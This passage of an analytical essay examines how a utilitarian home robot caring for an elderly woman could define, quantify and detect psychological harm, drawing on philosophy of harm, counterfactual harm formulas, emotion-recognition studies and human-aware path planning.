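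Fearnley and colleagues also draw on the regulation of social media. The United Kingdom's Online Safety Act of 2023 defines harm as "physical or psychological" and makes it an offence to knowingly send false information intending to cause "non-trivial" harm of either kind. That threshold is far below a psychiatric illness. Fearnley and colleagues set theirs lower still, equating psychological harm with emotional or mental suffering or distress, including passing frustration, sadness and anger. They argue that if engineers required a diagnosis, the definition would not reflect how users experience harm.

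With a threshold this low, almost any conversation carries some risk of psychological harm. But a system can still be safe if that risk is acceptable, so a robot may count the woman's irritation at a reminder as a harm and remind her anyway. A utilitarian calculation can likewise include mild distress as a small number, so a designer needs no minimum level below which distress is left out.

The proposal is partly about what the word "safety" should cover, and a definition cannot prove that distress matters. The paper also excludes systemic harms, such as the erosion of democratic norms, because engineers cannot yet identify and assess them reliably, and someone could object to including distress on the same grounds. Fearnley and colleagues reply that psychologists now have better data and assessment tools, but many of these tools are questionnaires, which someone in a situation like that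 of the woman in the hallway may not want to fill in.

### Concepts that keep widening

The psychologist Nick Haslam raises a more general doubt about low thresholds. In 2016 he argued that concepts such as trauma, abuse, bullying and mental illness had been expanding since about the 1980s, which he called "concept creep". In an interview for *How "trauma" became a front in the culture war* (McBain, 2022), he says that concepts expand in two ways. They come to cover new kinds of cases, as when people began to apply "abuse" to emotional as well as physical acts, and they come to cover milder cases. In 1980, the American manual of psychiatric diagnosis limited trauma to events "outside the range of usual human experience", such as torture and combat, and excluded bereavement and marital conflict. Later editions relaxed this definition, and some practitioners now argue that infidelity can cause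 a traumatic response.

If the meaning of "harm" keeps changing, a robot might count the same night in the kitchen as harmless in one decade and very harmful in another. The result also depends on who supplies the numbers. Haslam found that people on the political left, and to some extent anxious people, tend to hold broader concepts of harm. A designer who asked volunteers to rate the harm of a barred door would therefore get different answers from different volunteers.

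Haslam credits the broader concepts with exposing cruelty that people used to tolerate, and with helping to make coercive control in relationships a crime. He does not conclude that the older, narrower concepts were right, but he thinks the broader ones have drawbacks. People may become less resilient if they define themselves by what they have suffered, and calling both an insult and a punch "violence" may make the punch seem less serious.

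Concept creep is a bigger problem for a threshold than for a graded scale. If psychiatrists widen a diagnosis and the robot gives every case of it the same weight, the newly included mild cases count as much as severe ones. On a graded scale, an insult can count for a small fraction as much as a punch, whatever people call it. Designers can also protect the scale by attaching numbers to descriptions, such as "has not left the house for a month because she is afraid of falling", instead of to labels such as "trauma". If the robot makes a woman less resilient by telling her that she is traumatised, it should count that effect too.

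The estimated prevalence of mental disorders rose by 24% between 1990 and 2023, after adjustment for age. Changes to the official criteria should not explain much of the rise, because most of the underlying surveys used the same edition of the diagnostic manual and the GBD collaborators corrected for differences in definition. But people may have become more willing to describe their feelings as symptoms, which could have inflated the estimates.

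### Harm and offence

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may use force against a person only to prevent harm to others, and that disliking what someone does is not enough. He described a religious bigot who complains that other people hurt his feelings by persisting in their own worship. Mill thought a believer's feeling for his own opinion was not comparable to the offence someone else takes at his holding it.

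Joel Feinberg developed the distinction between harm and offence for criminal law. In *Harm to Others* (1984), he defined harm as a wrongful setback to a person's interests. Disgust, embarrassment and annoyance usually set back no interest, so he treated them separately in *Offense to Others* (1985). He argued there that legislators may restrict some offensive conduct after weighing how intense, lasting and easily avoided the offence is against the value of the conduct.

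Feinberg's definition supports counting psychological injury as harm. Burstow wrongfully set back his victim's interest in being able to live without constant dread. The distinction casts doubt only on counting passing distress. Even there, Mill and Feinberg were asking what society may forbid, whereas the robot has to calculate how badly off people are. Mill observed that the losers in a competitive examination suffer but have no right to be spared that suffering. One can think their disappointment is bad for them without wanting to abolish examinations.

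For a utilitarian robot, however, this separation is hard to maintain, because everything in the sum influences what the robot does. Suppose the woman's neighbour is upset whenever a carer of another religion visits her. A robot that counts all distress must count his, and with enough neighbours like him it might stop letting the carer in. A designer can add a rule that ignores distress at other people's private choices, and most people would probably want one. But a hedonist cannot justify the rule by claiming that the neighbour's distress does not affect his welfare, because it is as real as anyone else's.

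### A robot that must not upset anyone

Clarke recounts that a mind-reading robot in Asimov's fiction takes the First Law's ban on injuring humans to mean it must tell people what they want to hear. In another passage, a character reasons that even rejecting a friendly gesture would be an injury. Since the First Law also covers inaction, a robot that counted upset as harm would have to interrupt family arguments and hide bad news.

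Suppose the daughter wants to persuade her mother to sleep downstairs. The conversation will upset the mother, which counts as −4, and a fall counts as −100, as before. If moving her bed cuts her chance of a fall over the next year from 30% to 20%, the expected harm from falls drops by 10 points. A robot that must never allow anyone to be upset would stop the conversation, whereas one that adds up harms over the year would let them talk. The objection therefore applies much more to an absolute ban on upsetting people than to counting upset as one harm among others.

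Counting psychological harm can also protect freedom. The robot doesn't bar the kitchen door, for example, because that would humiliate the woman. But a robot that gives more weight to what it can detect will still tend to prevent difficult conversations. A camera can detect the mother's tears immediately, while the benefits of the conversation may come months later or in a form that no sensor registers, such as the daughter's relief at having finally said that she is exhausted. Designers would have to give some weight to people's freedom to upset one another, or forbid the robot to intervene when they do.

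### From a passing fright to a diagnosis

The arguments support counting different states of mind. The table compares them for three things that could happen to the woman.

| Basis for counting | A minute's fright | A lasting fear of walking, without a diagnosis | Diagnosed depression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | Yes, slightly | Yes | Yes |
| Desire theories | If she wants to avoid it | If she wants to be free of it | If she wants to be free of it |
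| Objective lists | If distress is on the list | Yes, as lost functioning | Yes |
| Disease statistics | No | No | Yes |
| English criminal law on bodily harm | No | No | Yes, with psychiatric evidence |
| EU product liability | No | No | Yes, if certified and serious enough |
| Fearnley and colleagues' definition of safety | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The case is strongest for diagnosed illness, which statisticians and courts already count. For a fright or a humiliating night, the case depends mainly on theories of welfare, which a utilitarian robot cannot ignore because its utilities are supposed to represent welfare. The most troubling gap is lasting fear without a diagnosis. It could keep the woman in her chair for years, but a robot that used a medical or legal threshold would record no harm.

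## Defining psychological harm so that it can be measured

Psychologists have no agreed definition of psychological harm that a robot's designers could use. In *Laws are introduced globally to reduce ‘psychological harm’ online*, Osman (2025) summarises her review of 80 years of clinical, forensic and cognitive research, which found no standard measure of psychological harm and no agreement on where it ends and mental disorder begins. A lasting but undiagnosed fear of walking falls at that disputed boundary. She counts 17 tools for measuring cyberbullying alone, and because they don't all align, nobody knows accurately how common the harm is. Some tools leave out cases severe enough to need psychiatric treatment, while others fail to exclude people who are faking. Two robots using different tools could record different amounts of harm from the same message to the same girl.

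Jenkins and Ayton (2025), in *Risk and the Regulatory Challenges of Smart Consumer Products*, doubt that "psychological harm" names a scientific phenomenon. They think it may be a common-sense notion that has gained momentum without evidence, although British officials already use it in assessing product risks. They also cite a survey about ten internet-connected products, such as pet feeders and door locks. When people were asked to describe the biggest risk, only 0.49% of their answers mentioned anything psychological. The survey is better evidence of what people worry about than of what harms them, and probably few respondents were imagining a robot that blocks a kitchen door.

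A common-sense notion can become measurable if we find something that changes regularly with it. People talked about hot and cold long before they had thermometers, which rely on a substance, such as mercury, that changes regularly with heat. For psychological harm, one candidate is how well a person functions.

### A drop in functioning

Heath (2025), in *Commentary on ‘psychological harm’*, proposes a general definition of psychological harm as "a sustained drop in stable functioning, negatively impacting wellbeing". Osman quotes this definition and considers it viable because it resembles the legal treatment of bodily injury, where a court compares a person's condition with an earlier level of functioning. A robot would need a variable for each part of the definition.

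Suppose the daughter scores her mother's functioning from 0 to 100 every day. If the score covers only activities, such as washing, walking to the kitchen and answering the phone, the mother gets full marks even if she does them all in terror. The score could also cover concentration and control over fear, but then somebody would have to ask the mother about them.

To define "stable," the designers must choose a period and a tolerance. They might average the last 90 days and ignore any drop smaller than twice the usual day-to-day variation. A woman who averages 70 and typically varies by 5 points would then have to fall below 60 before the robot recorded harm. Another woman with the same average, whose illness gives her good weeks and bad weeks, might vary by 20 points and would have to fall below 30. The test would therefore protect the second woman less, even though she may be easier to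 hurt.

The designers could define "sustained" as two weeks below the line. If every day has to be below it, one good day restarts the count. If only the average has to be below it, three terrible days would count as a sustained drop, because three days at 0 and eleven normal days at 70 average 55.

The last condition, about wellbeing, stops the robot from recording harm when the woman happily gives up her night walks. But it brings back the dispute about welfare, since a hedonist would say that Nagel's brain-injured man has lost hardly any wellbeing.

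Heath's definition covers psychological injury but leaves out distress. It excludes a minute of terror, however intense, and even 365 such minutes if the robot startles the woman every night and she recovers by breakfast. It also works poorly for people who are already unwell. A woman who has been severely depressed for ten years may score 8 out of 100, which leaves almost no room for a further drop.

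The robot can also miss slow harm. If the barred door lowers the woman's functioning score by one point a week, her average over the last 90 days will never be more than about 6 points above her present score. A robot that ignored drops of less than 10 points would record no harm, although she would lose 52 points in a year. The designers could instead use her score on the day the robot arrives as a fixed baseline, but then the robot would record ordinary ageing as harm.

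### Recovery time

Osman suggests grading severity by how long recovery takes: a week, a month, a year or never. This is practical because a day is the same length for everybody, and counting days doesn't require anyone to assign a number to shame.

Recovery time doesn't measure how far a person's functioning drops. A 40-point drop that heals steadily over 30 days amounts to 600 point-days, which is the average loss of 20 points multiplied by 30 days. A 5-point drop that heals steadily over 240 days also amounts to 600 point-days, but it would count as eight times as severe if measured by recovery time alone. Point-days capture both the depth and the length of the harm, but they rely on the score again.

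Recovery also depends on what happens after the injury. If the daughter takes a month off work to walk with her mother every day, the fear may pass sooner, and the robot's mistake will look milder because of the daughter's help. The robot has to choose before any recovery begins, so it can only forecast recovery times, perhaps from records of similar people.

### Doubts about a number

Heath argues that a metric of psychological harm has many problems and "may not be worthwhile", but she thinks susceptibility to such harm can be measured. A home robot could use that information, for example, to speak more softly to someone who startles easily. However, susceptibility affects the chance of harm without determining how severe the harm is.

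Her conclusion is more convincing when applied to regulators than to a utilitarian robot. Jenkins and Ayton describe a baby monitor that a stranger hacks to talk to a child while the parents are downstairs. A regulator can require better passwords without calculating how frightened the child was, but the robot in the hallway has to compare a humiliation with a risk of falling.

Zeelenberg and Kogler (2025), in *A note on psychological harm as a policy instrument*, accept that psychological harm is real and can be severe. They object that it is hard to assess objectively, which makes fraud possible, and that its unpredictability makes it virtually impossible to prevent. The fraud objection is strongest when money is at stake. The woman gains no compensation by exaggerating to her robot, but if she dislikes its reminders to take her pills, she could stop them by saying they distress her terribly.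 She might also hide her fear because she thinks her daughter will move her into a care home, which may be harder to discover because nobody complains.

Forensic psychologists check for false claims by looking for independent evidence. According to Osman, they combine psychiatric assessments with evidence of physical outcomes such as neurological damage and changes in behaviour such as substance abuse. This makes sense before a court awards damages, but a robot that required it would miss nearly all ordinary distress, because a humiliating night rarely leaves any such evidence. The robot would do better to accept a person's word for small decisions and look for support before large ones, such as never warning that person about a wet floor again.

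### Two baselines

A drop must be measured from a baseline, which can be either the person's earlier state or the state she would have been in if the robot had acted differently. The two baselines can lead to opposite conclusions about whether there was a drop.

Suppose the robot arrives a few weeks after the woman's fall, when her distress is 40 on a scale from 0 to 100, where higher is worse. Left alone, she would have regained her confidence and reached 15 by June. Instead, the robot follows her around and comments on every step, and in June she is at 30. She is 10 points better off than when the robot arrived, but 15 points worse off than she would have been without it. The reverse can happen when the daughter moves out. The woman's distress rises from 20 to 60, but it would have reached 75 without the robot's company. Comparing her with her earlier state would show a large harm, even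 though the robot was helping her.

Philosophers have defended versions of both baselines. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, describe an account in which people suffer harm when they lose some quantity of a basic good, and a higher-level harm when something prevents them from gaining one. The higher level would cover the woman's stalled recovery. They object that this account cannot attribute harm to a cause, so it cannot distinguish patients killed by their doctors from patients killed by their disease. Osman's proposal for the law combines a record of how the person was before with an estimate of how ill she would be now without the event. That combination suits a robot too, since the record is among the best evidence for the estimate.

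A robot that only maximises expected utility can choose without either baseline, because subtracting the same 30 points from every option doesn't change their order. A robot needs a baseline to treat causing harm as worse than failing to help, and its designers need one to find out afterwards whether it hurt her.

### Harm as a formula

Richens and colleagues start with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% and does nothing for the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Under either, 80% survive, but treatment 2 kills some people who would have lived without it, and doctors prefer treatment 1. To capture the difference, the paper compares what happened with what would have happened under a default action:

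h = Σ P(y\*) × max(0, U(y\*) − U(y))

Here U is utility, y is the actual outcome, y\* is an outcome the person might have had under the default action, and P(y\*) is its probability given everything that happened. The max replaces negative differences with zero, so an outcome that would have been worse doesn't reduce the harm. With "no treatment" as the default, treatment 1 harms nobody and treatment 2 harms 10% of patients.

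The formula also works on a distress score. Suppose the robot blocks the doorway, and the woman's distress the next morning is 50. If it had done nothing, she would have had an 80% chance of making her tea and waking at 20, and a 20% chance of falling and being at 70. If each point of distress lowers utility by one point, the harm is 0.8 × 30 = 24. The matching formula for benefit gives 0.2 × 20 = 4. Benefit minus harm is −20, which equals the change in expected utility, since doing nothing would have led to an average distress of 30.

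Richens and colleagues then let designers give harm extra weight by subtracting λ × h from utility. Suppose the robot considers suggesting that the woman ring her estranged sister. The call has a 60% chance of leaving her 20 points calmer and a 40% chance of leaving her 25 points more distressed. The expected benefit is 12 and the expected harm is 10, so a robot that only maximises expected utility suggests the call. With λ at 0.5, the robot subtracts another 5, which lowers the total from 2 to -3, so it doesn't suggest the call. A classic utilitarian has no reason to set λ above zero, because on that view losing a point of welfare matters exactly as much as gaining one.

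Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use a default level of utility instead of a default action. An action harms someone if it leaves her below the default and if it, rather than some alternative, caused that outcome rather than a better one. A waiter who gets no tip is worse off than he could have been in any country, but he suffers harm only where he could expect a tip. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, add the amount:

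harm = max(0, min(d, u(o′)) − u(o))

Here o is the actual outcome, o′ is the better one, and d is the default. If several alternatives qualify, the formula uses the one that gives the largest harm.

Their test of causation is broader than asking what would have happened otherwise. In one of their examples, a driverless car swerves into a safety fence to avoid a stationary car, injuring its driver less than the other collision would have. They count the injury as a harm, because he would have been unhurt without either collision, but not as a "strict" harm, because the real alternative was worse. By the same reasoning, the woman's humiliation at having the doorway blocked is still recorded as a harm on a night when blocking it saves her from a fall, and the manufacturer has to justify it.

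For the blocked doorway, the choice of baseline gives these results:

| Baseline | Harm, in points of distress |
|---|---|
| Her distress before she got up, say 25 | 25 |
| Richens and colleagues, with "do nothing" as the default action | 24 |
| Richens and colleagues, with "block the doorway" as the default action | 0 |
| Beckers and colleagues, with a default of 30, an ordinary night before her fall | 20 |
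| Beckers and colleagues, with a default of 50, an ordinary night since her fall | 0 |

The zeros are worrying because a manufacturer could get one by making the barred door the factory setting and the other by treating the woman's fear as normal. *Quantifying Harm* contains a medical case in which changing the default reverses the decision. A drug keeps a patient stable at a utility of 0.5, while surgery has a 90% chance of curing him completely (utility 1) and a 10% chance of killing him (utility 0). If the default is full health, the drug's harm is 0.5 and the surgery's expected harm is 0.1, so surgery is better. If the patient has got used to the drug and the default is 0.5, the drug's harm is zero and the surgery's is 0.05, so the drug is better. Similarly, a robot that treated the woman's present fear as the default and only minimised harm would never encourage her to try the stairs.

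Each group criticises the other's default. Beckers and colleagues point out that if the default action is "no treatment", a hospital that treats nobody harms nobody. Richens and colleagues allow for this by choosing a default that fits the agent's duties, so a doctor who fails to give the standard treatment does cause harm. They object to a default outcome with the example of a woman who keeps her golf clubs, unaware that giving one to an acquaintance would have protected him from a robber. For the robbery to count as a harm, the default outcome must be better than the victim's state after it, but then her failure to give him a club also counts as a harm. For a home robot, a default action has the advantage that people can debate it in plain terms, such as whether the robot should normally stay still when someone gets up at night. But this dispute matters less to a utilitarian, who thinks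 failing to prevent suffering is as bad as causing it.

Richens and colleagues' approach has been tested once on psychiatric symptoms. They applied it to a model of how the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole reduces symptom severity, with no drug as the default. The dose with the greatest expected improvement was 19.3 mg a day, and with λ at 100 the best dose fell to 17.3 mg. A dose somewhat below the standard optimum could cut expected harm by 90% while reducing the improvement by only 2%. They could estimate the effect of each dose from randomised trial data. No randomised trial has measured how barring a door affects elderly women, so the 80% and 20% in the kitchen example would have to come from another source.

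### A diagnosis or a score

Designers could avoid much of this by counting only diagnosed disorders, as many courts do. DSM-5, the American diagnostic manual, defines a mental disorder as a "clinically significant disturbance" in thinking, emotion regulation or behaviour that reflects an underlying dysfunction (quoted in Amoretti and Lalumera). Requiring a diagnosis also helps guard against fraud, because a trained outsider assesses the person.

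A designer who defines harm as disorder still needs to define harm. The philosopher Jerome Wakefield holds that disorders are harmful dysfunctions, and *On Harm* (2021) quotes his view that "harmful" is a value term based on social norms. On that account, someone has to judge a condition harmful before calling it a disorder, so the designer relies on that judgement without examining it. Cooper (2015), in *Must disorders cause harm?*, asks whether someone who has symptoms but suffers no harm should receive a diagnosis. If they should, disorders need not be harmful, and a robot that counts diagnoses will count some people who have not been harmed.

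The alternative is to measure distress with a continuous score. Suppose, for comparison, that a doctor diagnoses an anxiety disorder when a patient's distress score stays above 60 for some weeks, although real diagnoses depend on more than one number.

| Event | Distress | New diagnosis? | Harm in point-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| A voice in the dark frightens a woman | 20 to 70 for a minute | No | 0.03 |
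| A woman becomes afraid of walking | 20 to 45 for a year | No | 9,125 |
| Mild anxiety gets slightly worse | 58 to 62 for 30 days | Yes | 120 |
| An existing anxiety disorder gets much worse | 65 to 90 for 30 days | No | 750 |
| A widow cries over old photographs | 20 to 50 for three hours | No | 3.75 |

A robot that counted new diagnoses would ignore the year of fear and react only to the four-point rise. It would also have no reason to be gentle with someone who already had a diagnosis, because it could not cause her to receive the same one again. The threshold for diagnosis can also shift, since psychiatric concepts have tended to widen over the decades.

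A robot that uses a score ranks those cases roughly correctly, but it counts the widow's evening as a harm unless it also has information that she wanted it.

Scores are also noisy, and a harm formula that replaces negative differences with zero counts some of that noise as harm. Suppose nothing happens to the woman for a year, but her measured distress varies randomly around her baseline, with a standard deviation of 5 points. If the robot adds up the points above the baseline and ignores those below it, it records about 2 points of harm a day on average, or about 730 point-days over the year. That is nearly as much as the month-long worsening of an anxiety disorder in the table.

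*Quantifying Harm* offers a partial remedy, though it does so for another purpose. It replaces the single default with an interval within which an outcome is neither a harm nor a benefit. If the robot ignores rises of up to 10 points, the false harm shrinks to about 15 point-days a year. But the robot would then also miss most of a real 8-point rise that lasted all year, which amounts to 2,920 point-days. Averaging the scores over a month before comparing them with the baseline reduces the noise and keeps the 8 points, but almost entirely loses the minute's fright. A designer could use the monthly average for lasting harm, record frights separately as they happen, and use diagnoses to decide when the robot should call a doctor.

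## Detecting a person's psychological state

A robot has to infer distress from something it can record, such as a person's pulse, face or movements. This works well only if distress usually affects that signal and few other things do. For the woman at the kitchen door, every signal the robot could use has other common causes.

| Signal | What the robot records | What it might infer | What else could explain it |
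|---|---|---|---|
| Heart | A faster pulse, with less variation between beats | Fear | Walking, a fever |
| Skin | More sweat | Fear or anger | A warm room, exertion, pleasant excitement |
| Face | A tightened brow | Anger | Concentration, poor eyesight |
| Voice | Louder, faster speech | Anger | Poor hearing, a noisy television |
| Words | "I'm fine" | Contentment | Politeness, a wish to be left alone |
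| Questionnaire | Low ratings for distress | A good week | Faulty memory, fear of a care home |
| Movement | A step back | Fear of the robot | Making room for it, losing her balance |

### Pulse and sweat

A fright makes people sweat, and sweat makes skin conduct electricity better, so a wristband can record a peak in conductance within seconds. The wristband can also time the gaps between heartbeats, which usually vary less when someone is under stress. The Utilibot's wearable monitor would have supplied similar data.

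Both signals reflect arousal, or how stirred up a person is, whether pleasantly or unpleasantly. A grandchild's visit and a barred door could produce the same peak. A utilitarian robot has to add the pleasure of the visit to its total and subtract the distress of the barred door, but the wristband doesn't distinguish between them.

Physical exertion also makes a person's psychological state harder to detect. Novak, Mihelj and Munih (2010), in *Psychophysiological responses to different levels of cognitive and physical workload*, recorded heart rate, skin conductance, breathing and skin temperature while people did a task at three levels of difficulty and two levels of physical load. They ran the study because physical effort affects all these signals, so it is uncertain how useful they are when a person is also moving. A motion sensor can show that the woman is walking, but not how much of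 the rise in her pulse comes from walking and how much from fear.

In *User Experience and Physiological Response in Human-Robot Collaboration*, Gervasi, Aliev and colleagues (2022) compared wristband data with people's own reports. Forty-two people screwed two metal flanges to a base while a small robot arm placed the parts. Each person did the task 12 times in random order, once for every combination of three joint speeds (30, 90 and 270 degrees per second), two distances from the chest (30 and 40 cm) and two kinds of timing. In half the runs, the person pressed a button when ready for the next step, and in the other half, the arm continued after 25 seconds regardless. After each run, participants rated their feelings on a picture scale and answered seven questions about working with the robot.

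Participants reported more arousal with each increase in the robot arm's speed. Distance had little effect, though they trusted the arm slightly more when it stayed further away. When participants could not control the timing, they reported more discomfort, more arousal and less safety (p < 0.001 for each).

The wristband data showed little of this. Variation in the time between heartbeats did not differ significantly between any of the settings. Skin-conductance peaks were larger at medium speed than at low speed but did not differ significantly between low and high speed, and the effect of timing fell just short of significance. Even the medium-speed result needs checking, because the paper gives the same three p-values for skin conductance as for participants' sense of control, which may be a copying error. A robot that relied on the wristband could have concluded that people didn't mind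 losing control of the timing.

The participants' reports are also imperfect evidence, because the researchers had explained the settings beforehand and some people may have reported the discomfort they expected to feel. But the reports contain information that the wristband data lacks. At the lowest speed, people were calmest but rated their feelings as least pleasant, and some said they were bored. A robot that tried to minimise arousal would have chosen the speed that people enjoyed least.

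Earlier experiments found a larger effect of distance. Arai, Kato and Fujita (2010) varied how close a robot came to a worker, how fast it moved and whether it gave notice before moving. *Mental stress and safety awareness during human-robot collaboration* (Lu, Xie and colleagues, 2022) reports that both physiological measurements and questionnaires showed high stress when the robot came close or moved quickly towards the worker. Gervasi and colleagues suggest that distance mattered less in their own experiment because their robot arm was small. If so, a designer can't rely on tests of a different machine to set a safe distance for a home robot.

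Warnings can also be stressful. Kato and Arai (2009), in *Assessment of Mental Stress on Human Operators Induced by the Assembly Support*, found that adding a spoken guide and a light pointer to written instructions raised physiological signs of stress in assembly workers. The robot's voice in the hallway may therefore not be harmless, although a factory instruction is very different from a warning about a fall.

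Lu and colleagues restricted their review of 25 studies to healthy adults and short-term reactions. An 80-year-old who takes beta blockers, which slow the heart, may be terrified without much change in her pulse. People also get used to robots. In Gervasi and colleagues' experiment, skin-conductance peaks shrank over successive runs. A robot that learned the woman's normal reactions in its first week might therefore misjudge her reactions by the tenth week.

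### Accuracy on a stranger

Published accuracy figures depend heavily on whether the model has already had data from the person it is tested on. In *Does it Feel Safer?* (2024), Renz, Dargahi Nobari and colleagues had 20 male students build wooden toys while a robot arm worked at another table, put parts in front of them or placed parts in their hands. The students wore wristbands, cameras tracked their upper bodies, and a questionnaire after each task asked how demanding it had been. The researchers trained six kinds of model to classify stress as low, medium or high.

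The best model was right 99.9% of the time when the test data came from the same people as the training data. Accuracy across the six kinds of model fell to between 45% and 57% when the researchers tested them on a person left out of the training data. Since "low" meant a score below average, a program that always answered "low" might do about as well.

The way the researchers cut up the recordings probably explains much of the drop. They used overlapping stretches of data, typically 100 seconds long and starting 5 seconds apart, so neighbouring stretches shared 95 seconds. Every stretch from one task also had the same stress label. If one stretch was in the training data and its neighbour was in the test data, a model could label the second correctly by recognising the recording, without having learned anything about stress.

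When a home robot first arrives, the relevant figure is the one for strangers. The robot could improve by collecting labelled data from its owner, but she would have to keep telling it how she feels. Even then, it might not learn to detect a brief fright. Renz and colleagues gave each task a single label, which a moment of terror in a ten-minute task would barely affect.

### Faces

*Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, a 2019 review by Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues, found that people scowl when angry and smile when happy more often than chance would predict. But the same emotion produces different faces in different cultures, situations and people, and the same face can go with several emotions. These findings contradict the assumption, once common among psychologists and engineers, that each basic emotion has its own facial expression. A robot can therefore use a camera to detect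 a scowl reliably without being able to tell whether the person is angry.

Later work supports their conclusion. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* (2021) examined photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios. Of 13 emotion categories, the actors showed only fear, happiness and surprise with even moderate consistency. If professionals vary this much when trying to convey an emotion, a woman trying to hide one will probably be harder to read.

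Larger datasets give some reason for optimism. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* (2024) analysed 45,231 videos of people's reactions and found 12 dimensions of facial expression that distinguished between the experiences they reported. *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures* (2024) asked tens of thousands of people in six countries to mimic expressions and say what they meant. It used a neural network to identify 28 dimensions of meaning, and 63% of that meaning was the same across the countries. So faces contain more information than six basic emotions would suggest. But a pattern found across thousands of people can still be a poor guide to what one person feels at a particular moment.

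Mimicry also shows what an expression means to people, which may differ from what they feel when they make it spontaneously. *Faking It Isn't Making It* (Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo, 2025) argues that researchers have confused three questions: what faces people make, how accurately others read the feelings behind them, and how others respond to the faces regardless of those feelings. Most of the faces in traditional studies were posed, so the people making them often didn't have the matching feeling. Suppose volunteers label photographs as "distressed" or "calm", and a program agrees with them 95% of the time. That figure measures how well the program predicts the volunteers' labels. If the volunteers mistake the woman's polite smile for contentment, the program will make the same mistake.

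*What is missing in the study of emotion expression?* (Straulino, Scarpazza and Sartori, 2023) describes emotional displays as movements of the whole body that change with the situation. Reading the whole body could help a robot in a dark hallway, where the woman's hands and posture may be easier to see than her face. However, a stiff hip or a tremor can distort the emotional signal.

### Voices, words and context

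Fear can make a voice higher and faster, but the robot may hear only a few words from someone who has just woken up at two in the morning. To tell whether she is afraid, it would have to know how she normally sounds at that hour. Training a program on actors' voices creates the same problem as training it on posed faces, because acted fear may be clearer than fear that a person is trying to hide.

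Language models have made it much easier to interpret what people say. Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025), in *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, gave six models five standard tests. A typical question describes a situation and asks what the person in it is likely to feel, or what would help. The models averaged 81%, compared with 56% for people in earlier studies. Such a model could work out that a woman who says "Oh, lovely, locked out of my own kitchen" isn't pleased.

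However, the tests supply a clear written description of the situation and score answers against what experts or most people consider correct. The robot must work out the situation itself from a dim video and half a sentence, and the right answer is what this particular woman feels, which may be unusual.

Multimodal models, which accept images and sound as well as text, can interpret a face together with its surroundings, as people do. In the study of actors, volunteers judged the photographs differently with the scenarios than without them. Context makes a guess more accurate when people react in the usual way, but it also makes the guess less independent. Suppose a model labels the woman at the barred door "humiliated", but labels her "tired" when the designers crop the door out of the video. Most of the first answer then came from the door. The model has estimated how people generally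 feel about barred doors, so the robot can't use that answer to check its own forecast of how she would react.

### Asking, and watching what people do

The robot could ask its owner how she feels. She knows things about her feelings that a wristband can't record, and a questionnaire can cover several months. But people misremember, and they may have reasons to exaggerate or hide distress. Some also say they are fine out of politeness. Repeated questions are a nuisance, and asking someone in the dark whether she is frightened may frighten her.

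Observing what people do avoids some of this politeness. In a 1991 experiment that Lu and colleagues describe, Karwowski and others asked people to walk towards a robot and stop where they thought its arm could just reach them. The robot's size and speed and the angle of approach affected where people stopped. Stopping distance measures how dangerous people think a robot is, which may differ from how frightened they are. The woman might stand well back without fear because she understands how far the robot's arm extends, or stay close because she needs something to hold.

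A button marked "leave me alone" would give clearer evidence of distress than a step back. It might also reduce that distress, since Gervasi and colleagues' participants felt better when they controlled the timing. However, some of them preferred not to have to press anything, and a frightened woman with both hands on the wall can't reach a button, so an unpressed button would be weak evidence that a person was content.

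### Distance, speed and visibility as substitutes

Many designers have the robot control physical quantities that usually accompany comfort, rather than try to detect a person's psychological state. Renz and colleagues report that Arai and his co-workers recommended, based on their experiments, that an industrial robot stay more than 2 metres from people, move towards them at less than 500 mm per second and announce its movements.

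Sisbot, Alami and colleagues, in *Navigation in the Presence of Humans*, turned similar ideas into a path planner in 2005. The planner divides the floor into a grid and gives each square a cost. It can combine the costs as a weighted sum:

C(x, y) = w₁ × C_safety(x, y) + w₂ × C_visibility(x, y)

C_safety is highest at the person and falls with distance along a bell-shaped curve. It reaches zero at about 3 metres if the person is sitting and about 2 metres if she is standing, because a standing person can move away more easily. C_visibility reflects how far she would have to turn her eyes or head to see the robot. It is low in front of her, high behind her, and negligible beyond 3 or 4 metres. Squares hidden behind furniture have a separate cost, which is higher the closer they are to her, so that the robot doesn't suddenly appear right beside her. The robot then looks for the path with the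 lowest total cost.

The weights w₁ and w₂ determine how the planner trades one kind of discomfort against another. Suppose a square 1 metre in front of the woman has a safety cost of 6 and a visibility cost of 0, while one 2 metres behind her has costs of 2 and 5. With both weights at 1, the totals are 6 and 7, so the robot passes in front. If the designer doubles w₁, the totals become 12 and 9, and the robot passes behind. By choosing the weights, the designer decides whether being crowded is worse than having a machine behind one's back, and the robot applies that decision to everyone.

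Sisbot and colleagues call the ranges in their safety grid "only estimates", and in their own trial a reasonable guess proved wrong. A robot brought a television remote control to volunteers seated in a mock living room. The researchers expected people to prefer an approach from the front, where they could see the robot throughout. Instead, 80% liked the frontal approach least, and 60% preferred the robot to come from the right. The researchers suspected that people dislike a robot approaching from the direction their legs stick out. The planner nevertheless gives the area in front of a person the lowest visibility cost. A robot can stay visible without coming straight at someone, so a designer could add a cost for head-on approaches, but only after a trial has revealed the need for one. A later version, *A Human Aware Mobile Robot Motion Planner* (2007), accounts for people's preferences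 about where the robot stands and moves.

Making a robot better at avoiding collisions doesn't necessarily make people more comfortable. Renz and colleagues compared an arm that stopped only on impact with two that steered around people. One of the two treated the person as stationary each time it planned a movement, and the other predicted where the person would move. Prediction had worked better on objective measures in earlier work, but only the arm without it significantly reduced reported stress compared with the arm that stopped on impact. The researchers suggest that people struggled to understand why the predictive arm was dodging positions they had not yet reached.

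With fixed penalties, the robot doesn't have to guess the woman's feelings, and her daughter can inspect and change the settings. But the robot also ignores those feelings, so it keeps the same distance whether she is terrified of it or fond of it. This can also put her at physical risk. At 500 mm per second, a robot 4 metres away takes 8 seconds to reach her when she stumbles. Whoever sets the speed limit is therefore deciding how much delay to accept to avoid frightening her, even though the program contains no term for fright.

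### Why most alarms can be false

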